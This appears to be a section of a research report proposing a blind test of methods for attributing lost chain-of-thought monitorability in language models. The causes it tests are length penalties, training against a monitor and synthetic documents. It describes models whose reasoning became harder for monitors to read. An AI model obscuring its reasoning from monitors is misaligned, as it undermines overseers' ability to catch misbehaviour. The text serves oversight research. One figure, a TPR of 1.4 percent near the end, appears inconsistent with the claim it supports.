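### A blind test of the methods

Models with known damage could test every attribution method in the same way, provided that the investigators don't know which model is which:

1. One team takes copies of a single base model and damages them with a length penalty, training against a monitor or synthetic documents. Some copies get two causes and some get ordinary training with none. Chance decides which copy gets what.
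2. The team adjusts the amount of each kind of damage until the affected copies have about the same g-mean², so that severity doesn't give the cause away.
3. A second team gets the copies and the original model, but no training records. It has to name the causes in each copy and estimate how much each contributed.
4. The first team compares the answers with its records and with control runs for every combination.

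Using one base model matters because an investigator could otherwise identify the cause just by recognising the model. This was possible in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, where only the Qwen model was trained against a monitor.

Even a small test can be informative. Suppose there are 12 copies, and each is equally likely to have any one of the three causes or none. Guessing gets three right on average, and seven or more right only about 1.4 percent of the time. Copies with two causes are a harder test because the investigators also have to detect the interaction. For these, the first team should judge the estimated contributions against the scores of all four versions, not against the Shapley split alone, since another way of dividing the interaction could be just as valid.

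Repeating the test with different levels of access would show how much each kind of evidence helps investigators find the cause. One group might get only transcripts, which is close to what outsiders have for GPT-6 Astra. Another could also run the models with new prompts, and a third could train them further. If the first group did no better than chance, outside commentary on the cause of Astra's drop would deserve little weight, however detailed it was.

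Anwar and colleagues knew how they had damaged each model and were testing a repair rather than a diagnosis, so their experiments were not a blind test. OpenAI's experiments, which deliberately applied CoT pressure, also started from a known cause. Both sets of models would be a good start for a blind test, but the test should also include models with weaker damage. A method that recognises the damage in a model with a TPR of 1.4 percent may still fail on a model whose score has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70 for two reasons at once.
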